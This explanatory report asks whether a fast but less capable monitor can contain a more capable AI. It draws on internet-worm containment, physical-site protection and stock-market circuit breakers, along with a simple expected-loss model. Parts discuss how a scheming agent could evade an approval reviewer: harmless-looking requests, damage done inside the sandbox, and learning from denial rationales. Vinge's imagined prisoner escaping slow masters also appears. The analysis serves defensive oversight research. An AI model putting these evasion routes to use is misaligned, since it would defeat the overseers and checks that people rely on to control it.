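# Can a faster but less intelligent monitor contain a more capable AI?

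## Speed, quality and the time a monitor has to act

A monitor is a system that watches another system and can stop, delay or report it. Antivirus software is a monitor, and so is the circuit breaker that automatically halts trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. Now that language models work as agents, writing and running code or sending messages with little human involvement, AI developers use other models to monitor them.

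Containing a system, whether it is a program, a market, a person or an AI, means keeping the harm it does below a stated limit, whatever it intends. A monitor can have an advantage over the system by acting sooner or by recognising more. The second advantage is not always available, because people who build a very capable AI may have nothing equally capable that they trust to watch it. They may still have a weaker but faster monitor. Whether that is enough depends partly on what "speed" means and partly on how long the monitor has before it can no longer prevent the harm.

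### Speed and quality

The usual terms, speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence, come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the first as a system that can do whatever a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the second as a system at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". A human overseer therefore can't be faster or more intelligent than a quality superintelligence, so a faster monitor has to be a machine.

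The phrase "qualitatively more intelligent" is vague, and Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive capability. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, points out that there is no obvious way to multiply qualitative intelligence by a given factor, whereas ten times the speed has a clear meaning. For a monitor, a narrower definition is more useful. One side has a quality advantage if it can find or recognise things that the other cannot, given the same time.

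Vernor Vinge made much the same distinction two decades before Bostrom, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called human-type thinking at high speed "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a "strong" form that more speed alone would not produce. As an example, he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He evidently doubted it, but allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were rewired before being sped up.

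In the same essay, Vinge imagines being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he writes, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Three of those years would be about 95 seconds for the masters. With a fast, weak monitor and a slower, more capable AI, the monitor has the speed advantage instead. Vinge's two examples suggest that a million-fold advantage helps a lot between minds of the same kind, but perhaps very little between a dog and a human. Both are thought experiments, so neither settles how large a gap in quality speed can make up for.

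Bostrom gives one reason to expect more from speed. He argues that the kinds of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do as it stands, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. This helps a monitor that has years to act, but one with two seconds has only its direct reach and whatever its designers worked out beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives an example of such advance work. When somebody steals chewing gum from the retail chain Target, an employee reacts as fast as any individual would, and the company does no new thinking at that moment because it set up the procedures and incentives months or years earlier. Many fast, simple monitors likewise apply rules that people had time to think through, but a thief can study those rules too.

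### Two things called speed

Reaction time is the time from a harmful act to an effective stop, including detection, decision and execution. The thinking-time ratio is the amount of computation the monitor can do for each action of the system it watches.

Bostrom's best-known illustration of a fast mind shows the difference between thinking time and reaction time. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage, in which an emulation (a software copy of a human brain) runs at ten thousand times human speed and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, the emulation sees it fall over several hours. (A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so it would seem to last a little over an hour.) The emulation has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap, but it does not catch the cup. Its thinking-time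 ratio is enormous, yet any hand it used would still move at normal speed. An electrical fuse is the opposite case, since it reacts quickly without thinking.

If a monitor performs *c* units of computation per second and the watched system takes *a* actions per second, the monitor has *c*/*a* units of computation for each action. Speeding up the monitor or slowing down the watched system raises this ratio. For example, if an agent acts once every ten seconds, a monitor that runs continuously has ten seconds for each action. Doubling the monitor's speed or making the agent act once every twenty seconds would double the computation available for each action.

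A watched system can be slowed without making it less intelligent. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that running an emulation twice as fast takes about twice the computing power and about the same memory, so whoever controls the hardware can adjust speed separately from quality. Leong's proposal to run a superintelligence slowly under a faster, weaker overseer relies on this. Stock-market circuit breakers also raise the monitor's relative speed by acting on the watched system, in their case by halting trading.

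Slowing the agent and speeding up the monitor are not equivalent for reaction time, though. Slowing the agent gives the monitor more time only while the harm proceeds at the agent's pace. Once the agent has sent an email or let go of a cup, the time left depends on outside events. A faster processor in the monitor shortens detection and decision, but not the time needed to carry out the response, such as the four seconds a valve takes to close.

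Adding more monitors is a third way to gain thinking time, with a similar limitation. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. Likewise, parallel copies of a monitor can check more things per action without reaching a first verdict much sooner.

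The two kinds of speed also conflict. A monitor that uses its computation to think harder answers later, and the harm continues in the meantime. The solution is to make the watched system wait for the monitor's answer.

### Approval before action

When a monitor must approve each action before it takes effect, it does not have to react quickly enough to stop a harmful action already under way. A slow decision delays the action but causes no damage.

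OpenAI has a working monitor in Codex, its coding agent. Codex operates inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit within a set directory and run local commands. It needs permission for anything else, and the user used to be the one who gave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent grants or refuses permission after weighing the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer saw the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

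When an agent's actions are held for review, the monitor doesn't have to outpace the agent, but it still has to recognise harm. Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's recall, the share of harmful acts that it recognises as harmful. On synthetic cases of an overeager agent (unintended data transfers, weakened security settings, irreversible operations), recall was 90.3%. On prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, it was 99.3% for three serious kinds of attack and 90.2% over all categories, though most of the additional misses were attacks the reviewer judged too minor to block. On a harder benchmark, which credits the reviewer if it would reject any action in a whole run, recall was 96.1%. More powerful models detected risk better in these evaluations, so the reviewer's quality still matters when actions are held for review.

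At a recall of 90.3%, seven independent attempts would give an agent a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one past the reviewer. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that learns from refusals could do better than that. OpenAI's system gives a rationale with each denial, which helps an honest agent find a safe path but might also show a dishonest one how to avoid being blocked. The system also ends the run after repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee security or defend against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

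### The timing condition

Where actions do not wait, the monitor has a deadline. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the watched system no longer prevents the harm. If that moment comes a time *T* after the harmful act begins, then

reaction time τ = detection + decision + execution < *T*.

People who guard physical sites have long worked with this condition. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a Sandia National Laboratories training text on guarding nuclear sites, calls it the principle of timely detection. The critical detection point is the last sensor on an intruder's route at which the guards can still arrive before the intruder finishes. Later alarms are excluded from the calculation, however reliable the sensors, because the guards would arrive too late.

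Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) find the last point at which an alarm leaves enough time to respond by counting backwards from the intruder's escape. Climbing out over the fence takes 10 seconds, and crossing the open ground to reach it takes 30. If the response takes 100 seconds, an alarm raised as the intruder starts across the ground comes 60 seconds too late.

Matter scores each route an intruder could take by multiplying the probability that guards interrupt the intruder before the job is finished by the probability that they then win the fight. Guards who arrive in time 90% of the time and win half their fights protect the site 45% of the time. The site's overall score is the score for its worst route, since an intruder may well choose that one. Insiders are the hardest case because their knowledge, access and authority can bypass parts of the system. A capable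 AI agent with working credentials is more like an insider than an outside intruder.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) further divides detection into two steps, a division that also applies well to software. First a sensor picks something up, and then somebody assesses the cause of the alarm. The probability of detection is the product of the two steps' probabilities of success, so a sensor that trips every time is of little use if the assessor mistakes the intruder for an animal. The agency's guidance also treats delay as a separate function. Walls and locks make the intruder's task take longer, which gives responders more time to arrive, and slowing an AI is delay in the same sense.

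Car makers use a similar time limit for faults, though these are not deliberately timed. The safety standard ISO 26262 defines a fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. Engineers can record exactly when a fault begins, but according to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, industry practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. They propose marking that point with a threshold on a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from factors such as distance, relative speed and road conditions. If the onset of a hazard is this hard to determine for a car, it is unlikely to be obvious for an AI agent that has just copied a password.

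Security practitioners have similar simple formulas, which go back to *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998). In a later magazine article, Schwartau gives the basic one as *P* > *D* + *R*, which means that a system is secure if its protection lasts longer than detection and reaction take together. Nobody knows how long a network's protection will last, so Schwartau sets *P* to zero and calls *D* + *R* the exposure time. In an illustrative network, detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes 2 minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes 5 minutes and the repair takes 2 minutes, so the exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. About 98% of that comes after detection, so a detector ten times faster would save nine seconds. Managers then have to ask how much damage an intruder can do in the time that remains.

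### A model of expected loss

That question can go into a small model together with recall. The model is this report's own, a device for keeping the quantities apart, and its inputs below are invented. For one harmful act, the expected loss is

*L* = (1 − *r*)*D* + *r*·*d*(τ)

Here *r* is recall, *D* is now the full damage if nothing stops the act (Schwartau's *D* was detection time), and *d*(τ) is the damage done by the time a stop takes effect, at reaction time τ. The first term covers harmful acts that the monitor fails to recognise, which do the full damage *D*. The second covers those it recognises and stops, which do only *d*(τ).

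Suppose *D* = 100, *d*(τ) = 20 and *r* = 0.8. The loss is 20 + 16 = 36. An instant stop would remove the 16 but leave the 20, because speed affects only the second term. Raising recall to 0.95 at the old speed would reduce the loss to 5 + 19 = 24. Even perfect recall at that speed would leave a loss of 20 on every act. Which improvement reduces the loss more depends on the inputs.

| Case | Recall *r* | Damage before stop *d*(τ) | Expected loss *L* |
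|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 20 | 36 |
| Instant stop | 0.80 | 0 | 20 |
| Better recall, old speed | 0.95 | 20 | 24 |
| Harm nearly complete before the stop | 0.80 | 90 | 92 |
| The same, with better recall | 0.95 | 90 | 90.5 |
| Watched system evades recognition | 0.40 | 20 | 68 |
| The same, with an instant stop | 0.40 | 0 | 60 |

When harm is quick and easy to recognise, speed matters far more than recall: an instant stop would cut the 92 to 20, while better recall would barely change it. When the watched system can disguise what it does, speed would take only 8 points off the 68. A faster but less intelligent monitor is therefore likely to do well in the first situation and poorly in the second, and a quality advantage for the watched system tends to shift the situation from the first towards the second.

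The model treats *r* and τ as independent, but often they are not. Suppose the monitor could raise its recall from 0.8 to 0.95 by thinking longer. Compared with the starting point, this reduces the loss only if the damage before the stop stays below about 32.6. Under approval before action, *d* is zero however long the monitor thinks, so the trade-off disappears and the loss is (1 − *r*)*D*. With the recall that Trębacz and colleagues found for overeager actions, the loss is 9.7 out of 100, provided every harmful action goes through the approval step and real harmful actions resemble the synthetic ones.

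The formula so far does not penalise a monitor that stops everything. At machine speed, even a low rate of false stops, which are interventions against harmless behaviour, produces a large number of them. A monitor that wrongly stops 0.1% of a million harmless actions a day makes 1,000 false stops daily. If there are also ten harmful actions and recall is 0.8, it makes eight correct stops, so more than 99% of its stops are wrong. Investigating each stop for five minutes would occupy about ten people full time. Making the monitor faster does not reduce the number of false stops. Better recognition would, as would a higher threshold for stopping, but a higher threshold also lowers recall.

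False stops can also lead users to bypass the monitor. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who tired of approving Codex's requests by hand switched to a mode with no enforced limits, or approved commands they did not fully understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules that let any command beginning with "python" run without approval.

### Questions for each case

Real cases seldom come with values for *r*, *D* and *d*(τ), but five questions give a rough idea of them.

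- How long is the window? It runs from the first sign of harm to the point of no return, and it has to hold detection, decision and execution.
- What must the monitor recognise? A falling price or a rising altitude reading is a number to compare with a threshold. Bad intent behind an ordinary-looking command is much harder.
- Does the watched system adapt? Recall measured against faults or accidents may not survive an opponent that studies the monitor.
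- Can anyone undo the act? If so, the point of no return moves later, and a slow monitor may be good enough.
- What does a false stop cost? A coding agent that has to find another route loses a few seconds. Where a stop is itself dangerous, the monitor has to hold back until it is nearly certain, and that uses up part of the window.

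## Internet worms: how fast a simple defence must react

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without human help. An infected machine searches for others with the same security flaw, uses the flaw to break in, and leaves a copy that does the same.

The worms of the early 2000s are a clean test of reaction time because they followed a fixed program and did not adapt to the defence, unlike people who now attack with the help of AI agents. The harm is easy to measure roughly by counting infected machines. This count grows according to a simple equation, so one can calculate how many more machines are infected with each minute of delay.

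### How a worm grows

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, borrowed that equation from the study of infectious disease. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected by time *t*, then

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

Growth is proportional to *i* because every infected machine is searching. It is also proportional to 1 − *i*, because finding a machine that already has the worm achieves nothing. The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when almost none have the worm yet. For a worm that picks internet addresses at random from the 2³² available,

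β = *rN*/2³²

where *r* is the number of addresses each infected machine probes per second and *N* is the number of vulnerable machines. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

*i*(*t*) = e^(β(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(β(*t* − *T*)))

in which *T* is the moment when the worm has reached half of the machines. Well before *T* the curve is almost exactly exponential, and the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/β.

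Moore and colleagues based their numbers on Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours on July 19, 2001. They set *N* to 360,000 and *r* to 10 probes per second, so β is about 0.00084 per second. An infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim, and the infected population doubles about every 14 minutes.

The real Code-Red outbreak spread more slowly than the simulated one. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) compared its measurements with a curve in which each infected machine found 1.6 victims an hour, and *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted a rate of 1.8 to data from another site. The simulation's settings give a rate of 3.0, so its reaction times are probably shorter than Code-Red itself required.

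Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, spread far faster than Code-Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code-Red, a ratio of about 260. Both figures seem to be 1/β, the time one machine takes to find one victim, which for Slammer is 60 seconds divided by 7 victims a minute. Strict doubling times would be about 6 seconds and 26 minutes, with the same ratio. Code-Red had to wait for each address to reply before it could send itself. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase.

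Suppose each worm starts from one infected machine, and a defender wants to stop it at 1% of its vulnerable machines. For Code-Red, that limit is 3,600 machines, which the worm reaches after just under 12 doublings. This takes five to seven hours, depending on the doubling time used. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, so its limit is 750, which it reaches after between nine and ten doublings, or 60 to 80 seconds.

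Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. But the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines in the first ten minutes, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues conclude that the filtering relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. The response came too late even though Slammer was easy to recognise and block. It had an obvious signature and used a network port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that little else of importance used, so sites could block the port with almost no effect on other traffic.

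### What the simulations found

Moore and colleagues asked what any containment system would need. They varied the system's reaction time, its strategy, and how much of the network it covered. Reaction time here includes the time it takes to warn every participant.

The simplest strategy is an address blacklist. Participants drop all traffic from machines known to be infected, without needing to know anything about the worm. Content filtering instead drops any traffic that contains the worm's signature, a piece of data that identifies it. A person or program must first work out the signature, but one signature covers every copy of the worm.

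Moore and colleagues judged a defence by the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours. They considered 24 hours a fair lower bound on the time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure. (After Code-Red, it took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most machines.) The result depends heavily on luck in the first few infections. With no defence, a Code-Red-like worm reached 55% of machines after four hours on average, but an unlucky run could reach 80%. A system designed for the average outbreak would therefore fail regularly, so Moore and colleagues ran each case at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile.

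They first assumed that every machine took part and received warnings at the same moment.

| Probes per second | Infection limit | Reaction time needed, blacklist | Reaction time needed, content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code-Red) | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 (close to Slammer's growth) | 10% | not stated | 2 minutes |

The 20-minute limit for the blacklist equals 1/β. The reaction time *R* runs separately for each infected machine, which goes on infecting others until its own address is blacklisted. By then it has infected about β*R* others. If β*R* is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. At *R* = 10 minutes, an outbreak that starts with one machine ends with about two on average. At 25 minutes, each generation is about a quarter larger than the one before. Moore and colleagues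 found that any reaction time above 20 minutes would eventually let the worm reach every vulnerable machine.

A content filter has one deadline for the whole outbreak, because the worm spreads freely until the filter starts and then stops. The filter must start before the worm has infected a share *f* of the *N* machines, the most the defender will accept losing. Starting from a single machine, the worm takes about ln(*fN*)/β to reach that limit. For 1% of 360,000 machines, this is about eight times 1/β on average. In the simulations, which allow for outbreaks that spread faster than average by chance, the deadline is six times 1/β.

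So the better-informed defence can be six times slower and still contain Code-Red. A defender can either use a fast blacklist with no signature or take most of two hours to find the signature. Speed can therefore be traded against quality, though "quality" here means only knowing what one program looks like.

The ratio stays about the same for faster worms, but the extra time a signature allows shrinks. At Code-Red's speed, a defender using signatures has about 100 minutes more to react than one using a blacklist. At 100 probes per second the difference is 15 minutes, and at 1,000 it is less than two. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) notes that skilled people usually wrote the signatures. Writing them by hand might have been fast enough for Code-Red, but hardly for Slammer.

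### Recognising a worm in seconds

Software can recognise a worm much sooner if it uses a cruder description. In *Detecting Early Worm Propagation through Packet Matching*, Chen and Heidemann (2004) designed a detector for routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. It looks for ports that are busy in both directions, since an infected network both receives and sends the worm's probes. For each of those ports, it counts the different addresses that outgoing traffic tries to reach. If the count exceeds twice its long-term average, the router blocks the port.

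In a simulated Slammer outbreak, the detector found the worm four to five seconds after the first probe entered the protected network. By then, typically only one machine there was infected. The simulation did not include the time routers would take to send each other alerts, so a real system would be somewhat slower.

The same detector did much worse when the simulated worm aimed half its probes at neighbouring machines. It still raised the alarm in about four seconds, but this worm left less time to stop it. When the detector checked traffic once a second, almost every vulnerable machine in the network was infected by the time it blocked the worm. With sixteen checks a second, about 9% were infected.

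Chen and Heidemann also checked for false stops by replaying three hours of real traffic, and found none. But when they made the detector more sensitive, it mistook ordinary web traffic for a worm. Moore, Paxson and colleagues pointed out about Slammer that blocking a widely used port could do more damage than the worm. The detector also missed worms that scanned fewer than 25 addresses a second (Code-Red scanned about 11), because they did not stand out from normal traffic.

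### Gaps that speed cannot close

No real defence covers every machine. Moore and colleagues rebuilt their simulation on a map of the internet from the day of Code-Red, with 338,652 vulnerable machines in 6,378 separately run networks. They then deployed the content filter on only some of those networks, with the two-hour reaction time that had kept Code-Red infections below 1% under full coverage.

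When 75% of customer networks filtered the traffic entering and leaving them, the worm still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest internet providers worked better because so much traffic passes through them. The 20 largest could limit the worm to a minority of machines, and the 40 largest to less than 5%.

A faster worm, sending 100 probes per second, infected at least 18% of machines even with the 100 largest providers filtering, however quickly they reacted. These providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, leaving 1.1% open. A worm this fast normally finds a victim in two minutes. The growth equation implies that it would still double about every two hours using only the open paths, with a full day to spread.

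An open path therefore has the same effect as imperfect recall in the expected-loss formula, except that the loss also grows, because every machine infected through it starts searching for more. With the 100 largest providers filtering, infection could be kept below 1% only if the worm sent no more than 30 probes per second, however quickly the defence reacted. With half of all customer networks filtering, the limit was 2 probes per second, well below Code-Red's rate.

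### Slowing the worm down

A defender can also slow the worm instead of trying to react faster. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while an uninfected one mostly returns to those it has contacted recently. Limiting connections to new machines should therefore slow a worm and barely affect uninfected machines.

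The version of the throttle that Twycross and Williamson built at Hewlett-Packard keeps a list of the last five machines contacted. Connections to those machines go through at once. When the list is full, connections to any other machine join a queue, and the throttle releases one destination from it each second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, which rarely happens in normal use, the throttle blocks all further connections.

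The worm's own speed triggers the block, so the throttle doesn't need to recognise the worm. A worm that tries 20 new machines a second adds about 19 requests a second to the queue and should fill it in 5.3 seconds; the measured time was 5.44 seconds. Nimda, a worm from 2001, triggered the block after a quarter of a second and got one connection out. Slammer triggered it after 0.02 seconds and got none out.

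The defence also does little harm when it slows a legitimate program by mistake. A legitimate program that contacts an unusual number of new machines usually waits only a second or so. In early trials on researchers' own computers, nobody reported a slower network.

But a worm that tries only one new machine a second never fills the queue. With Code-Red's population of vulnerable machines, such a worm would double about every 2.3 hours instead of every 14 minutes. This agrees with Moore and colleagues' assessment that the throttle Williamson originally proposed, if installed on every machine, could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that growth would still be exponential. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to find a cure.

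Throttles are also less effective when only some machines have them. Brumley, Liu and colleagues calculated in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (2005) that throttles on half of all machines would slow a worm only by a factor of two, because the other machines would still spread it at full speed. Throttles on 90% would slow it by a factor of ten. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on a test network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes, and throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it reached only about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all 16, it could not spread.

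People have little incentive to install throttles that widely. A throttle stops a machine from infecting others but doesn't protect the machine itself, so, as Brumley and colleagues point out, those who install one are as likely to catch the worm as those who don't.

### Worms outside the model

Moore and colleagues name three kinds of worm that could defeat the defences they studied. Two of these kinds come from a paper Staniford and colleagues published the year before.

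The first is a worm that begins with a list of targets. A content filter has time to react mainly because a worm starts with a few infected machines searching at random. An attacker can skip much of this early phase by compiling a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets in advance. The worm divides the list among its copies and, by Staniford and colleagues' estimate, takes over all the vulnerable machines on it within seconds. If 5,000 machines on the list are vulnerable, the worm has passed 1% of a population of 360,000 before random searching begins, so a filter that reacts within two hours, or even two minutes, can no longer keep it below that limit. If the list covered nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet, the worm, which Staniford and colleagues call a flash worm, could infect them all in tens of seconds.

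A stealthy worm spreads along connections that machines are already making instead of scanning for targets, so its traffic looks normal. It spreads more slowly, which gives the defender more time, but the defender can't use that time until something detects the worm. Neither the throttle nor Chen and Heidemann's detector would have much to react to. Staniford and colleagues argued that such a worm could take over more than ten million machines. Moore and colleagues concede that both very fast and stealthy worms might defeat most practical ways of detecting and responding to an outbreak.

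A polymorphic worm changes its form as it spreads, so no single signature matches all its copies. In the extreme case, every infected machine needs its own signature. Content filtering then performs no better than a blacklist, and for a worm as fast as the simulated Code-Red, the time allowed to react falls from two hours to 20 minutes. A blacklist depends on knowing where traffic comes from, and Brumley and colleagues note that it fails when a worm can forge the sender's address, as worms that spread like Slammer can.

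## Stock-market circuit breakers: halting trading without understanding it

Like Williamson's worm throttle, a stock-market circuit breaker responds to a simple measurement. It halts trading when prices move past a set limit, whatever the cause. But unlike worms, traders know the rule, can see how close the market is to the trigger, and can change their behavior as it gets closer.

A circuit breaker also leaves most decisions to the traders. It pauses trading, and they then work out among themselves what price to trade at. If it succeeds, that is probably because people and programs with better judgement use the pause.

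### What the market-wide rule measures

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, summarises the market-wide rule for investors in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. The rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with the previous day's closing value.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
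| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, explains how a halt takes effect. From the 9:30 a.m. opening, a central data system receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the three thresholds. If the index has crossed one, the system sends a message, and each stock's main exchange orders a halt in that stock. During the 15 minutes, traders can generally enter and cancel orders but cannot trade. The main exchange then holds an auction to find a single price at which to match the waiting orders, without any official deciding what a share is worth.

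One part of this chain was much slower in March 2020, when the market-wide rule halted trading four times. Futures on the S&P 500, which are contracts to buy or sell at the index's value on a later date, trade at CME, an exchange group in Chicago. CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carries the halt messages, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each trigger. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. A minute's delay matters little in a 15-minute halt, but it would be far too long in some of the episodes described below.

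The exchanges have moved the thresholds several times, mostly in response to the most recent crisis. They adopted the first version in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. It halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 points and again at 400, then about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but these were still too low. On October 27 of that year, the breaker halted the market for the first time, after a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

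SEC staff later found little sign that the market had been short of buyers, so the first halt was in effect a false stop. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which set off the second halt and closed the market for the day. Many in the industry thought the breaker might have added to the selling, because the two triggers were close together and traders knew the second would end the day's trading. In 1998 the exchanges widened the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%, which turned out to be too wide in 2010.

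### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading because the fall stayed below 10%, and the 10% trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m. anyway. Terrence Duffy, testifying for CME as its chairman, told a Senate subcommittee that only a 20% fall would have halted trading at that time of day (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

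The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint report that September. According to the report, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The E-mini was the most heavily traded S&P 500 future. The firm's program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then sold them on, largely to one another. This trading raised the volume, so the investment firm's program sold faster. By 2:45 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

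Duffy described the final second. The E-mini was trading just below 1,070 points when several sellers pushed it down to 1,062. That triggered a stop order, a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. This order, for 150 contracts, moved the price to 1,060.25 and triggered more stop orders, which took it to 1,059. Another stop order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, where there were still more stop orders.

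At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME paused the market for five seconds. CME's system does this when stop orders would move the E-mini by six points or more, about half a percent at the time. During a pause, traders can change or cancel orders and enter new ones at a stated price, but nothing trades. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 over the next three minutes. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, prices recovered because fundamental buyers (traders who wanted to hold the contracts for longer than a few moments) eventually stepped in.

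CME's safeguard had no information about who was selling or why. Its designers had one pattern in mind, a chain of stop orders triggering each other, but that chain was only the last stage of the fall. The pause interrupted it without addressing the earlier stages, and the investment firm's program kept selling afterwards. A monitor that had to explain the fall before acting would have been useless at 2:45, because experts took months to produce an explanation and then disagreed. CME Group (2010) replied to the regulators that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up less than 9% of the volume traded while the firm was selling.

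It is harder to say how much of the recovery the pause caused. Duffy gave it much of the credit, but he was speaking for the company that built it. Five seconds gives a person very little time to reconsider, so the pause probably did more to help trading programs and people who had already decided to buy and only needed the price to stop moving. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 also turned upwards at about the same moment, even though it trades on the stock exchanges, which had no such pause. The fund may have followed the futures, as it often does, or the selling may have been ending anyway, and one event isn't enough to tell which.

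Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange used its own mechanism to slow trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after its slowdown began, and Accenture traded at one cent 104 seconds after its own. Duffy attributes this to orders going to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers and no comparable rule. Worms similarly got past filters by spreading through networks that had not installed them.

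### Bands for single stocks

After the flash crash, the exchanges lowered the market-wide triggers to the present 7%, 13% and 20%, and allowed the 7% and 13% halts until 3:25 p.m. They also adopted limit up-limit down, a safeguard for single stocks that applies on every exchange. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012, and it became permanent in 2019, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*.

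Limit up-limit down prevents a stock from trading outside a band centred on roughly its average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band extends 5% either way for the largest companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them below $95.

Because the band moves with the price, it measures how fast the price changes. A stock that loses 1% every five minutes could fall a long way without reaching the edge of the band. The market-wide rule measures the total fall from the previous day's close, however long the fall takes, so it would halt trading after about 35 minutes if the whole index fell at that pace.

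When the price gets stuck at the edge of the band, the exchanges wait 15 seconds. If ordinary trading has not resumed inside the band by then, the stock's main exchange must pause trading, normally for five minutes, and reopen it with an auction where traders set a new price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) explains that the pauses allow for "more fundamental price moves", as opposed to mistaken trades or a momentary lack of buyers. The 15-second wait works as a rough test of the cause, because a mistake should disappear within seconds once the band blocks it, whereas a real change in what investors will pay should outlast the wait.

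ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that several large exchanges would trade from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on December 6. Overnight trading already existed on private venues, but it made up 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts expected prices to move more at night than in the daytime because there would be so few buyers and sellers.

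The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary rules for those hours. The night-time bands do not move with the price. The lower band is 20% below the closing price or the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. is at $54, its band for the night is $40 to $64.80. Using both prices allows for news that arrives after the close. Low-priced stocks and funds that use borrowed money get wider bands.

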